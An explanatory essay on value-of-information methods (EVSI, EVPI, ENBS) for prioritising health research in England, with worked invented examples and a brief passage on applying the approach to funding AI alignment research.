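# Expected value of sample information in health research funding, and whether alignment research can use it

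## How health systems choose treatments and studies

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures how much a planned study is worth to the people who will use its results to make decisions. Health economists calculate it before a clinical study begins by estimating how much better later treatment decisions would be, on average, with the study's findings than without them. They then compare that gain with the cost of the study. EVSI is one of a group of measures called value of information (VOI). In medicine, these measures developed within health technology assessment (HTA), the formal review of the effects and costs of a treatment, test or device to guide its use.

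### Two choices

A health system with a limited budget has to choose which treatments to pay for on the evidence it has now. It also has to choose which studies to pay for, so that it can choose treatments better later. Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Priority setting for research in health care*, treat these as separate decisions. A health system should adopt a treatment if it offers the best expected value for money on present information. The case for more research depends on how much health and money would be lost if the option that looks best today turned out to be inferior. A health system can therefore sensibly adopt a treatment and pay for a trial of it in the same year. Because money spent on research could have been spent on care, Philips and colleagues argue that health systems should judge both kinds of spending by the same standard.

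In England, different bodies choose treatments and studies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance on treatments, and its most powerful form is the technology appraisal. If a NICE committee recommends a treatment in an appraisal, regulations require the National Health Service (NHS) to fund it, normally within three months (NICE 2022, appraisal manual, last updated 31 March 2026).

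The government put £1.7 billion into research through the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) in 2025/26, according to *NIHR Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), the NHS R&D Forum's news notice of the institute's yearly report. NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme funds studies of whether treatments and tests are effective, cost-effective and suitable for wider use. It holds six calls for proposals a year, according to Life Sciences Hub Wales' *Understanding NIHR Funding Programmes* (2026). Researchers propose their own topics in three, and NIHR commissions the work in the other three.

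When NICE finds gaps in the evidence while writing guidance, NIHR can fund studies to fill them. NICE reports that NIHR invested £211 million in such research over nearly twenty years. A newer rolling call has received 80 applications and funded 16 studies, worth £29 million in total. One of them is a £3.65 million study of how to reduce excessive bleeding in childbirth.

NICE's committees also have to consider the two choices together. When the evidence on a treatment is weak, a committee may recommend it only for use in research. NICE first asks the committee to consider how much the NHS could gain by revisiting the decision later, how long the research would take to produce findings, and how the recommendation would affect the feasibility of the research. In effect, the committee weighs what patients would gain from the treatment now against what they and later patients would gain from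 guidance based on stronger evidence.

### What a treatment is worth

Suppose a company offers a new tablet for a chronic illness. Under usual care, 40 of every 100 patients suffer a serious relapse. The tablet costs £7,000 per patient, and the best estimate is that it prevents half of the relapses. The decision problem is the choice between the tablet, usual care and any other option open to the NHS.

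To compare health with money, economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. Each state of health has a value on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death, and analysts multiply that value by the time a patient spends in the state, so two years at 0.5 make one QALY. NICE prefers values based on patients' answers to a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, weighted by the preferences of the general public. Suppose a relapse in the example lowers a patient's value by 0.5 for three years, a loss of 1.5 QALYs, and costs the NHS £5,000 in hospital care.

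A decision model uses such assumptions to calculate the expected outcomes of each option. In this example, the tablet prevents 20 relapses per 100 patients, or 0.2 per patient. That gains 0.3 QALYs and saves £1,000 per patient, which reduces the extra cost from £7,000 to £6,000. The tablet therefore costs £20,000 per QALY gained. Real models use the same logic, but they follow patients through many states of health, often for the rest of their lives, and discount later costs and benefits (NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year for both).

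Whether £20,000 is a good price depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. The reasoning is that when a budget is fixed, money for a new treatment comes out of other patients' care, so the threshold should reflect the health those patients lose. NICE's current range for technology appraisals is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. NICE says the government decided to raise the range. No government had changed the core threshold in the 26 years since NICE began its work. Papers from before the change use lower figures, such as the £20,000 to £30,000 in Minelli and Baio's *Value of Information* (2015).

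The committees do not treat either end of the range as a strict cut-off, because NICE lacks full information about the care that new treatments displace. Below £25,000, the decision normally depends on the cost-effectiveness estimate and whether the treatment is an acceptable use of NHS money. Above £25,000, the committee must also consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out, and any effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment must get stronger as the figure rises. The threshold is £100,000 for treatments for very rare diseases that go through a separate programme.

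Given a threshold, economists can calculate an option's net benefit in money by multiplying its QALYs by the threshold and subtracting its costs. Compared with usual care, the tablet's net benefit per patient is 0.3 × £25,000 − £6,000, or £1,500. At £35,000 per QALY, it is £4,500. Both figures are positive, so on current evidence the NHS should adopt the tablet.

### What if the estimate is wrong?

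A small early trial might leave it plausible that the tablet prevents well over or well under half of relapses. Analysts describe this uncertainty with a prior distribution, which is the set of probabilities they give to the possible values of an unknown quantity before a new study. A very simple prior for the tablet has three possible values.

| Relapses prevented | Probability | QALYs gained per patient | Extra cost per patient | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY |
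|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 4 | 0.18 | £6,400 | −£1,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.30 | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| 70% | 1 in 4 | 0.42 | £5,600 | £4,900 |

The average net benefit is still £1,500, so adoption remains the right choice for now. But there is a one in four chance that each patient on the tablet represents a loss of £1,900 to the health system, and a trial could reveal this before the NHS commits. The tablet stops being good value when it prevents less than about 41% of relapses. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of point the trigger value. If the whole prior lay above 41%, doctors might still be very unsure how well the tablet works, but a trial of its effect on relapses could not change the decision and so would have no value for it.

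A trial's value depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. At £35,000 per QALY, there is still a one in four chance that the tablet is worse value than usual care, but the loss would be only £100 per patient. A trial that was attractive at the lower threshold is therefore worth very little at the higher one.

In a real model nearly every input is uncertain, including the risk of relapse under usual care, the health lost in a relapse and the hospital bill. In probabilistic analysis, analysts give each input its own distribution. A computer then draws one value from each, runs the model, records the net benefit of every option and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the tablet does worse than usual care is an estimate of the probability that adopting it would be a mistake, and the tablet's average net benefit over all the runs is an estimate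 of its expected net benefit. That average can differ from the result of a single run with average inputs. In an invented example by Woods and colleagues, a health programme averts 2,000 disability-adjusted life years (a measure of lost health common in global health work) if the main input takes its average value, but 1,868 on average across the prior.

NICE wants its committees to rely on probabilistic results where possible. It asks analysts to justify their distributions with evidence, and points them to formal methods of eliciting expert opinion where data are lacking. Any estimate of a study's value depends on these prior distributions, and if they are too narrow, a useful trial can appear not worth running.

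### The usual ways of ranking research

Most funders of health research begin with experts rather than a decision model. *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting* (Andronis, 2015) describes how panels of researchers, clinicians, funders' representatives and, increasingly, members of the public discuss proposals. The panels tend to judge individual proposals on scientific criteria: whether the plan is sound, whether the team can recruit enough patients, and whether it can finish the work. They infer the benefit to patients through discussion, and funders do not routinely ask for an estimate of it.

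Many priority-setting exercises add more structure to the same kind of judgement. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* (Yoshida, 2016) reviewed 165 exercises from 2001 to 2014. The most common tool, used in 26%, was the CHNRI method, in which experts score research ideas against set criteria. The Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, followed at 24%. A further 19% combined panel interviews with focus groups, and about 3% reported no clear process. The overview *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes* reports that World Health Organization staff and advisers drew up almost 70% of the organization's research priorities without ranking them by likely health impact, feasibility or cost. Minelli and Baio complain that such consensus tends to lack transparency and can let special interests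 influence the outcome. Structured scoring partly answers this complaint because outsiders can see the scores, but it does not show what a given trial would change.

Another approach is to fund research on the diseases with the greatest burden, measured in deaths, disability or cost. This can expose neglected areas, but it does not help a funder choose a study within them. If a disease kills many people but nobody seriously doubts its treatment, another trial of that treatment would achieve little. More generally, Philips and colleagues argue that the value of research in a clinical area is the sum of its value for each treatment decision in that area, so a low-burden disease may well have a study worth funding.

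Variation in practice is a more specific signal. If doctors in one region prescribe a drug far more often than doctors in the next, perhaps nobody knows who is right, and a trial could settle it. Puhan, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities*, note that a trial can change prescribing, as the Women's Health Initiative did for hormone replacement therapy after the menopause. But doctors also differ because some have not taken up existing findings, and more research would do little to fix that.

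Models of expected payback go further and estimate a trial's effects in numbers. Analysts list the trial's possible results, usually one favourable to the treatment and one unfavourable, though newer models also allow for an inconclusive one. They then estimate how clinical practice would change after each result, and compare the resulting costs and health with those expected without the trial. This is close to what VOI does, but payback models measure the value of research by changes in practice. Andronis notes the criticism that they can favour fields with a lot of practice to change over fields with a lot of doubt about the right treatment. Philips and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the analyst has to decide in advance which treatment is appropriate, which is what the trial is supposed to find out.

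VOI starts instead from the chance that the present choice is wrong and the loss that would follow. It doesn't have to replace the other approaches entirely, because, as Minelli and Baio point out, disease burden, variation in practice and expert opinion can all be inputs to a VOI model. The estimated value of a study rises with the number of patients it could help, so research on rare diseases may look like poor value. A funder who cares about fairness will have to correct for that by other means.

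This way of thinking can also help a funder decide what kind of study to pay for, because a model has many inputs. Puhan and colleagues use the example of roflumilast, a drug that reduces flare-ups of a chronic lung disease but can cause depression, anxiety and stomach trouble. They ran a model of its benefits and harms 100,000 times for men under 65 at moderate risk of a flare-up, and the harms outweighed the benefits in almost every run. The American drug regulator had nevertheless asked the manufacturer for another randomised trial, which found much the same effect as the earlier ones, a rate of flare-ups about 13% lower. Puhan and colleagues thought the balance was more likely to shift with a survey of how patients weigh flare-ups against psychiatric harms, or with better data on how often such patients become depressed or anxious without the drug. Their verdict on roflumilast needs some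 caution, because they left out costs and chose the weights themselves, counting a flare-up twice as much as a new case of depression. Their reliance on weights they chose themselves somewhat strengthens the case for the survey.

### Close to a decision

Andronis explains that these methods apply to studies of existing treatments already known to be safe and potentially effective, and that they derive a study's value from better recommendations about those treatments. Woods and colleagues likewise separate basic and preclinical science from research meant to inform health spending in the near future. British funders divide research in a similar way. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences, the Medical Research Council covers discovery through to early clinical research, while NIHR money covers early clinical to applied work. An economist can list the options that a trial of the invented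 tablet would inform, but there may not yet be any treatment to list for an experiment on how a protein folds.

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and avoid serious harm. Its funders have to choose between research agendas, which are programmes of related studies that each pursue one approach. One such agenda is interpretability, which tries to understand an AI model from its internal workings. A funder with a limited budget cannot fully fund every agenda and does not know beforehand which will produce useful results. Health economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Their method would require the funder to name the decision a study is supposed to improve and to assign probabilities to what the study might find. This looks feasible for some alignment studies. For example, a test of whether a monitoring tool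 catches misbehaviour bears directly on whether a developer should rely on that tool. It looks harder for work on how a neural network represents concepts, which is closer to the protein experiment.

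## Theory: calculating what a study is worth before it is run

The theory behind EVSI comes from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer asked how much a manager should pay for a sample of data before making an uncertain choice. They listed the results the sample might give, worked out the best choice after each one, and compared the average payoff with the expected payoff of choosing at once. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied this reasoning to health technologies and argued that significance tests should play no part in deciding which ones to adopt. Early uses of EVSI in medicine dealt mainly with how large a trial should be and how to divide patients between its arms. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, extended it to decision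 models with many uncertain inputs.

### The value of perfect information

On current evidence, the NHS should adopt the invented tablet because its average net benefit is £1,500 per patient. Suppose someone could reveal the tablet's true effect before the NHS decides. If the tablet prevents 50% or 70% of relapses, the NHS adopts it anyway and gains nothing from knowing. If it prevents only 30%, the NHS keeps usual care and avoids a loss of £1,900 per patient. There is a one in four chance of this, so knowing the true effect is worth a quarter of £1,900, or £475 per patient on average.

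The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding. In its formula, θ stands for all the uncertain inputs, and NB(d, θ) is the net benefit of option d when the inputs take the values θ. E is the average over the prior distribution, and max is the value of the best option.

EVPI = E( max NB(d, θ) ) − max E( NB(d, θ) )

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. In the first, the decision-maker learns θ before picking the best option, and the net benefit is averaged over all possible values of θ, which gives £1,975 for the tablet. In the second, the decision-maker has to pick one option for all values of θ, which gives £1,500. An analyst who has already done a probabilistic analysis can calculate the difference between the two terms without running the model again. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support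 Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) explains that the analyst takes the net benefit of the best option in each run, averages these figures, and subtracts the highest average that any single option achieves.

Raising the threshold to £35,000 per QALY cuts the tablet's EVPI from £475 to £25 per patient, although the chance of a wrong choice is still one in four. For this reason, Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015) warn in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* that reporting only the probability that a treatment is cost-effective can greatly overstate how much a decision depends on the uncertainty.

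No single study removes all uncertainty, and a funder usually wants to know which inputs deserve research. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one input, or one group of inputs, exactly. If θ₁ is the input of interest, then

EVPPI = E( max E( NB(d, θ) | θ₁ ) ) − max E( NB(d, θ) )

The vertical bar means "given". The decision-maker learns θ₁, averages over everything still unknown, and picks the best option. The outer average then runs over the possible values of θ₁.

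Suppose the hospital bill for a relapse, which we have so far fixed at £5,000, is equally likely to be £2,000 or £8,000. The tablet saves more money when relapses are expensive, so its average net benefit would be £900 with the low bill and £2,100 with the high one. The NHS should adopt it in both cases, so the EVPPI of the hospital bill is zero even though the bill is uncertain. The EVPPI of the tablet's effect is still £475.

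Adding up such figures input by input would be a mistake, because inputs can together change a decision that none of them would change alone. Suppose a treatment has an average net benefit of £1,500 and depends on two independent inputs, each equally likely to raise or lower that figure by £1,000. Neither input can reverse the decision by itself, so each has an EVPPI of zero. But there is a one in four chance that both are unfavourable and the treatment has a net loss of £500, so learning both is worth £125 per patient.

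### The value of a real study

A trial reports an estimate with a margin of error, so in the formula for EVSI the decision-maker learns only y, the data the study might produce:

EVSI = E( max E( NB(d, θ) | y ) ) − max E( NB(d, θ) )

To calculate the first term, the analyst draws a possible truth from the prior distribution and simulates the data that a trial of the chosen size would produce if it were true. The analyst then updates the prior with those data by Bayes' rule and records the highest expected net benefit among the options. The analyst repeats this for many possible truths and averages the results. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis because it is an analysis, done before a study is run, of the beliefs people would hold after it. Realistic models require heavy computation, and much of the later technical literature is about shortcuts.

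The formula implies that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who then chooses the best option. After any result y, the decision-maker can still keep the option that looked best beforehand, so the best option given y is at least as good in expectation. Averaged over all the results the study might give, the old option is worth exactly what it was worth at the start. The first term of the formula therefore can't be smaller than the second.

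EVSI is zero when the same option would be best whatever the study found, as would be the case for the tablet if the whole prior lay above the 41% trigger value.

EVSI can never exceed EVPI, because someone who knew the true value of θ could simulate the trial and make any choice that a person with real trial data could make. David Blackwell proved more generally in 1951 that experiment A is worth at least as much as experiment B to every decision-maker if and only if one could produce B's results by adding random noise to A's. Before counting costs, a larger trial is therefore worth at least as much as a smaller one of the same design, since an analyst could discard the extra data.

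These results hold on average, so a particular trial can still mislead. They also assume that the decision-maker updates beliefs correctly, pays nothing for the data and loses nothing by waiting for them.

### An invented trial

Another invented treatment has a prior distribution closer to those in published studies. Its extra net benefit per patient over usual care is normally distributed, with a mean of £500 and a standard deviation of £1,000. A published economic study of surgery, *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, made similar assumptions. It used a normal distribution for net benefit, a 3.5% discount rate and a five-year horizon.

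On these figures the NHS should adopt the new treatment, with a 31% chance that it is worse value than usual care. For a choice between two options with a normal prior, the value of information has a short formula. Let m be the expected extra net benefit, here £500, and let s be the standard deviation of what the decision-maker's estimate might become once the information arrives. Then for a positive m

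value per patient = s × f(m/s) − m × F(−m/s)

where f is the height of the standard normal curve and F is the area under it to the left of a point. With perfect information the estimate moves all the way to the truth, so s is the full £1,000. EVPI is then £1,000 × 0.3521 − £500 × 0.3085, or about £198 per patient.

A trial moves the estimate only part of the way from the prior mean to the trial's result. Suppose net benefit varies between individual patients with a standard deviation of £10,000 in each arm. With n patients per arm, the variance of the difference between the arms' averages is 2 × 10,000² / n. With 400 patients per arm, the variance is 500,000 and the standard error is £707. The prior variance is 1,000,000, twice as large, so the trial's result gets twice the weight of the prior mean. Since the prior mean is £500, the updated estimate is (£500 + 2 × the trial's result) / 3.

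The NHS would go back to usual care only if this updated estimate were negative, which requires a trial result worse than −£250. A result of −£700, for example, would lower the updated estimate to −£300, so dropping the treatment would save £300 per later patient. Before the trial is run, the possible updated estimates have a standard deviation of 1,000,000 / √1,500,000, or £816. The formula then gives £816 × 0.3307 − £500 × 0.2701, or about £135 per patient. This average combines a 27% chance that the trial reverses the decision with an average gain of about £500 per patient when it does.

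The trial might wrongly reverse the decision. If the treatment's true net benefit is £500, there is about a 14% chance that an unlucky sample gives a result below −£250 and the NHS drops a good treatment. The £135 already allows for such errors.

With 200 patients per arm, EVSI is about £100, half the value of perfect information. With 800 per arm, it is about £161, or 81% of that value. Each doubling of the sample adds less than the one before, because the remaining error is smaller and less likely to affect the choice.

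The value of information also depends on how close the two options are. If the treatment's expected net benefit were zero, the NHS would have no reason to prefer either option, and EVPI would double to £399 per patient. If the expected net benefit were £5,000, with the same standard deviation, the 400-per-arm trial would be worth less than a penny per patient. The trial would cut the variance of the estimate by two thirds in both cases.

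*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes how analysts can also apply VOI when a model only has to estimate something, such as the number of strokes that cleaner air would prevent, with no set of options to choose between. The "decision" is then which number to report, and the value of a study is the expected reduction in variance. This measure can rank studies by how much each would sharpen the estimate, but it cannot show whether a study is worth its cost, because variance is not in pounds or QALYs. It would give the trial the same score at an expected net benefit of £5,000 as at £500.

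### Scaling up and subtracting the cost

A trial's result helps every later patient for whom doctors face the same choice. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is EVSI for everyone affected, minus the cost of the study:

ENBS = EVSI per patient × N − cost of the study

Here N is the number of patients whose treatment the result can still influence, with later patients discounted. Suppose 5,000 patients a year need treatment, the decision horizon is ten years, and the trial's results arrive after three years. Patients in the first three years are treated too early to benefit. If we count each year's patients at the end of the year and discount at 3.5% a year, N is 5,000 × (1/1.035⁴ + 1/1.035⁵ + … + 1/1.035¹⁰), or about 27,575. The trial costs £1.5 million plus £2,000 per participant, paid at the start.

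| Patients per arm | Results after | EVSI per patient | EVSI for all patients | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 years | £100 | £2.75m | £2.3m | +£0.45m |
| 400 | 3 years | £135 | £3.72m | £3.1m | +£0.62m |
| 800 | 3 years | £161 | £4.44m | £4.7m | −£0.26m |
| 400 | 6 years | £135 | £2.02m | £3.1m | −£1.1m |

Going from 200 to 400 patients per arm costs another £0.8 million and adds £0.97 million of value, so the extra patients are worth recruiting. Going from 400 to 800 costs another £1.6 million and adds only £0.72 million. The largest trial gives the most precise answer and is worth the most to patients, but the extra money would do more good in ordinary care. On these figures, the best size is about 335 per arm, with an ENBS of £0.65 million. The ENBS at 400 per arm is so close to this that a funder would have little reason to worry about the difference.

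Analysts can extend this comparison to any number of designs. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compared 24 possible trials of an online programme to help people keep weight off, with 3,000 simulated results for each.

In the example, delay lowers ENBS more than a poor choice of sample size does. If the 400-per-arm trial takes six years to report, its accuracy and cost are unchanged, but only four years of patients can benefit, and ENBS falls to about −£1.1 million. Making the trial more precise would not make it worthwhile, because even perfect information arriving after six years would be worth only £2.96 million to these patients, less than the £3.1 million the trial costs.

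*Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* gives a simple formula for the whole population: EVSI per person, times the number of patients a year, times the years in the horizon. The formula ignores how long a trial takes, so the 400-per-arm trial is worth £6.75 million whether the results take three years or six. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) shows why such figures are too high. Earlier models subtracted the patients inside the trial from the number who could benefit, but ignored everyone outside it who received treatment during recruitment, follow-up and analysis. Slow recruitment makes the overestimate worse for large trials, so allowing for time tends to favour smaller ones.

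The horizon affects the result just as much and is much harder to know. If a better treatment replaced this one after seven years instead of ten, the three-year trial with 400 per arm would have an ENBS of about −£0.86 million. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues advise analysts to test their results against different population sizes.

A funder can often avoid calculating EVSI. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues propose using EVPI for the whole population as a first test. If a study would cost more than perfect information is worth, no design at that price can be good value. A study that passes this test may still be poor value. In the example, all three trial sizes cost less than the £5.45 million that perfect information after three years would be worth, but the largest trial costs more than its own results are worth.

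The table leaves out the cost of giving some trial patients usual care. If the NHS adopts the treatment now, each of these patients gives up an expected £500 of net benefit. For 400 of them that is £0.2 million, which would lower the best ENBS in the table from £0.62 million to £0.42 million.

### Why significance tests settle neither question

Researchers usually judge a trial by whether its result is statistically significant. By convention, this means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the treatments were equally effective. Claxton argued that this convention is arbitrary and irrelevant to the choice between treatments, which should be based on expected net benefit, however uncertain it is.

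*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post explaining Claxton's paper, points out that patients have to receive one treatment or the other. Not adopting a new treatment is therefore a choice to keep usual care, and if that choice is wrong, patients lose just as much as they would from wrongly adopting the new treatment. Yet a significance test requires strong evidence for moving away from usual care and none for staying with it, merely because usual care came first.

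The invented treatment has an expected net benefit of £500 per patient with a standard deviation of £1,000, so the benefit is far from statistically significant. Rejecting the treatment for that reason would give up an expected £500 per patient, or £2.5 million a year across 5,000 patients, to avoid a possible loss that the average already takes into account.

A free trial can do harm if the decision that follows depends on statistical significance. Suppose the NHS runs the 400-per-arm trial at no cost and then uses the treatment only if the trial alone shows a significant benefit, which requires an observed benefit of about £1,386 or more. The expected net benefit for later patients is then £368 each. It would be £500 if the NHS adopted the treatment without a trial, and £635 if it ran the trial and then chose the option with the higher expected net benefit. Free information cannot hurt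 a decision-maker who chooses the best option afterwards, but the significance rule often leads to the worse choice. For instance, a trial result of +£1,000 is not significant, so the NHS would reject the treatment, although the result should raise the estimated benefit from £500 to £833.

If a new treatment is worse than the existing one, adopting it causes a loss, and the calculation of expected net benefit includes that loss in proportion to its probability. Some defenders of significance tests would say that the tests at least protect patients from treatments that don't work. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues in response that if two treatments are equal, it makes no difference which one the health system picks. This argument applies only when the treatments have exactly the same net benefit, which takes into account costs as well as health.

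A stricter or looser significance level would not solve the problem, as Gelman (2024) shows in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. In Gelman's example, an innovation has a cost C, a study estimates its benefit with a standard error s, and the prior distribution of the benefit has a standard deviation σ₀. The decision rule is to accept the innovation if the estimated benefit exceeds C × (1 + (s/σ₀)²), while the significance-testing rule is to accept it if the estimate exceeds some fixed multiple of s. The two thresholds are different functions of s, so no choice of multiple makes the rules agree for every study.

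With a cost of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 2, the usual 5% test can be either more lenient or stricter than the decision rule. In a precise study with a standard error of 0.25, the decision rule requires an estimated benefit of about 1.02, while the test requires only 0.49 and so would accept an innovation whose estimated benefit is about half its cost. In a less precise study with a standard error of 1, the decision rule requires 1.25 and the test requires 1.96. Testing net benefit instead of benefit would prevent the test from being too lenient in the precise study, but would make it even stricter in the less precise one.

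Statistical significance is no better a guide to whether more research is needed. Suppose a treatment for a million patients a year has an expected net benefit of £2,000 per patient with a standard deviation of £1,000, which would be significant in an ordinary test. EVPI is only £8.49 per patient, but across a million patients that is about £8.5 million a year, which could pay for a large trial. The treatment in the worked example is far from significant, but if only 50 patients a year needed it, perfect information would be worth about £82,000 over ten years, less than almost any trial costs.

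The rule can favour a treatment that probably isn't cost-effective. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues describe one that a health system should adopt even though its probability of being cost-effective is only 47.2%. Its possible gains are larger than its possible losses, so the average is favourable. Following the rule means considering the average outcome and ignoring the spread around it, which economists call being risk-neutral. Jackson and colleagues state this as an assumption of the method. It seems reasonable for a health system that makes many decisions of moderate size, since good and bad luck will tend to offset each other.

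Claxton, Eggington and colleagues accept adoption on weak evidence only if the health system decides at the same time whether to pay for more research. They also want analysts to widen the prior distributions when the existing studies may be biased, so a committee that distrusts a company's trial should account for that distrust in the model.

### When adoption is hard to reverse

The weak point in this argument is the premise that the decision cannot wait. The blog post on Claxton's paper first claims that decision-makers have to choose now, but ends by allowing that they can withhold their money until more evidence arrives. Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, based the main reply on the possibility of waiting. If adoption is difficult to undo, adopting today removes the option of deciding later with better information.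 Palmer and Smith argue that analysts should count the value of that lost option as a cost of adopting.

In their example, an investment costs £4,500 and yields benefits every year forever. There is a 40% chance that the benefits are £400 a year and a 60% chance that they are £200. At a discount rate of 5%, investing now has an expected net value of £1,100. If waiting a year would reveal the actual benefits, the health system could wait and invest only if they were high, which has an expected net value of £1,333. Waiting is better by £233, even though investing now has a positive expected value.

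Palmer and Smith also give a general formula for values that drift unpredictably over time. With a 5% discount rate and an annual standard deviation of 10% in the estimated value, benefits should exceed costs by 37% before a health system commits, which would in effect lower a threshold of £20,000 per QALY to about £14,600.

Whether adoption is irreversible depends on more than its upfront cost. Palmer and Smith note that a hospital may be able to resell expensive equipment. A screening programme can cost little to set up and still be almost impossible to withdraw once the public expects it.

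Palmer and Smith's model is a limited guide to medical research because it assumes that uncertainty clears up on its own over time. Doubts about a drug's future price may do that, but doubts about whether a treatment works usually remain until somebody pays for a study. Palmer and Smith suggest combining their approach with Claxton's. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) sets out three options for a treatment with a positive but uncertain net benefit: adopt it without a trial, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) shows that the value of waiting for evidence can be estimated as EVSI.

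Suppose the NHS could never withdraw the invented treatment once it had adopted it. Waiting three years for the 400-per-arm trial would give up about £7.0 million of expected benefit to patients, and the trial would cost another £3.1 million. The better decision afterwards would be worth only £3.7 million, so the NHS should adopt at once. But if the expected net benefit were £50 per patient instead of £500, with the same standard deviation, waiting would give up only £0.7 million and the better decision would be worth £8.3 million. After paying for the trial, waiting would be worth about £4.5 million more than adopting at once, so the NHS should wait even though the treatment's expected net benefit is positive.

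In most real cases, a treatment can be withdrawn, but at some cost. Suppose withdrawing the original treatment, which has an expected net benefit of £500, would cost the NHS the equivalent of £300 for each later patient. The NHS would then withdraw it only if the updated estimate fell below −£300. The chance of a reversal drops from 27% to 16%, and the gain from each reversal is smaller. EVSI falls from £135 to about £71 per patient, and ENBS falls from +£0.62 million to about −£1.15 million. The treatment is still worth adopting, but the trial is no longer worth running alongside it.

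Palmer and Smith's reply therefore changes Claxton's rule for adoption. A positive expected net benefit is enough when withdrawing the treatment costs little, but otherwise the health system has to compare adopting now with waiting for a trial. The reply does not support significance tests, because the 5% level does not depend on withdrawal costs, the number of patients waiting or the time a trial would take. Palmer and Claxton later worked together on *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer, Longworth and colleagues, 2011), which treats approval, price and research as connected decisions, since negotiating a lower price also changes how much the health system stands to lose if the treatment disappoints.

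## Simulation studies: which computing methods work

The short formula that gave £135 per patient for the invented trial applies to a choice between two options with a normal prior. A model that follows patients through ten states of health has no such formula, so analysts have to estimate EVSI by simulation. For a long time this took so much computing that few of them tried, and Heath and Baio (2017), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo*, give the computing burden as one reason EVSI was rarely used in practice.

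### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard method for preposterior analysis is nested Monte Carlo, which runs one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws a possible set of true input values from the prior distribution, generates a study result from them and updates the prior. The inner simulation then draws sets of inputs from the updated distribution, runs the decision model with each set and averages the net benefit of each option. The computer records the highest average and repeats the process with a new draw from the prior.

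For the invented trial, a line of algebra can replace the inner simulation. In a realistic model, the updated distribution usually has no formula, so the computer must draw hundreds or thousands of values from it and run the whole model for each one. Heath and Baio give about 1,000 simulated studies, with at least 600 draws for each, as standard choices. Valuing one trial design therefore takes at least 600,000 model runs. That many runs take 100 minutes at a hundredth of a second each, and almost seven days at one second each. A model that simulates patients one by one can take a minute per run, which brings the total to more than a year. Comparing ten sample sizes takes ten times as long.

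Even 1,000 simulated studies can be too few. For the invented trial, they would leave a typical random error of about £10 per patient, or £0.27 million across the 27,575 patients who could benefit. The ENBS of the 400-per-arm trial is only £0.17 million higher than that of the 200-per-arm trial, so the simulation could easily rank them wrongly. Too few draws in the inner simulation tend to make EVSI look too high, because the computer picks the option with the highest average, and when the averages are noisy, it tends to pick one that chance has inflated.

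### Four faster methods

*Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) gives instructions for four methods that avoid most of this work. All four start from a probabilistic analysis the analyst has already run. Its output is a table in which each row holds one set of inputs and the net benefit of every option. The methods differ in how they estimate the expected net benefit after each simulated study.

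*Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Strong, Oakley and colleagues, 2015) uses regression. The analyst simulates one study for each row of the table and reduces its data to a few summary figures, such as the difference between the arms. A regression then predicts net benefit from those figures, and each prediction estimates the expected net benefit after that result. For the invented trial, the regression line would be close to £167 plus two thirds of the trial's result, so a result of −£700 gives −£300, as before. The analyst never has to rerun the model, but the estimate will be wrong if the summary figures leave out relevant information or the regression fits badly. A good fit is hard to achieve when a study measures more than five or six outcomes.

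*An efficient estimator for the expected value of sample information* (Menzies, 2016) uses importance sampling, which reweights the existing rows. The analyst first averages out the inputs that the study would not measure, as in an EVPPI calculation. For each simulated study, every row then gets a weight proportional to how likely the study's data would be if that row were true. After a trial result of −£700, a row with a true net benefit of +£1,500 gets less than 1% of the weight of a row at −£700. The weighted average of the rows' net benefits is the updated expected net benefit. This method works for any number of outcomes, but it becomes unreliable for large studies, because their data are so precise that almost every row gets a weight near zero, which leaves too few rows to average.

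The Gaussian approximation of Jalal and Alarid-Escudero (2018) treats the prior distribution as if it came from an earlier study with n₀ participants. A new study with n participants gets a weight of n / (n + n₀), and the prior gets the rest. In the invented trial, the prior is equivalent to 200 patients per arm, so a trial with 400 per arm gets a weight of two thirds. The updated estimates therefore have two thirds of the prior variance, which gives the standard deviation of £816 used earlier. In a full model, the analyst narrows the distribution of each input in this way and uses a regression to convert the inputs into net benefit. Once n₀ is known, trying another sample size takes almost no extra time. The method can be inaccurate when n₀ is small, and its regression has the same limitation with many outcomes as the method of Strong and colleagues.

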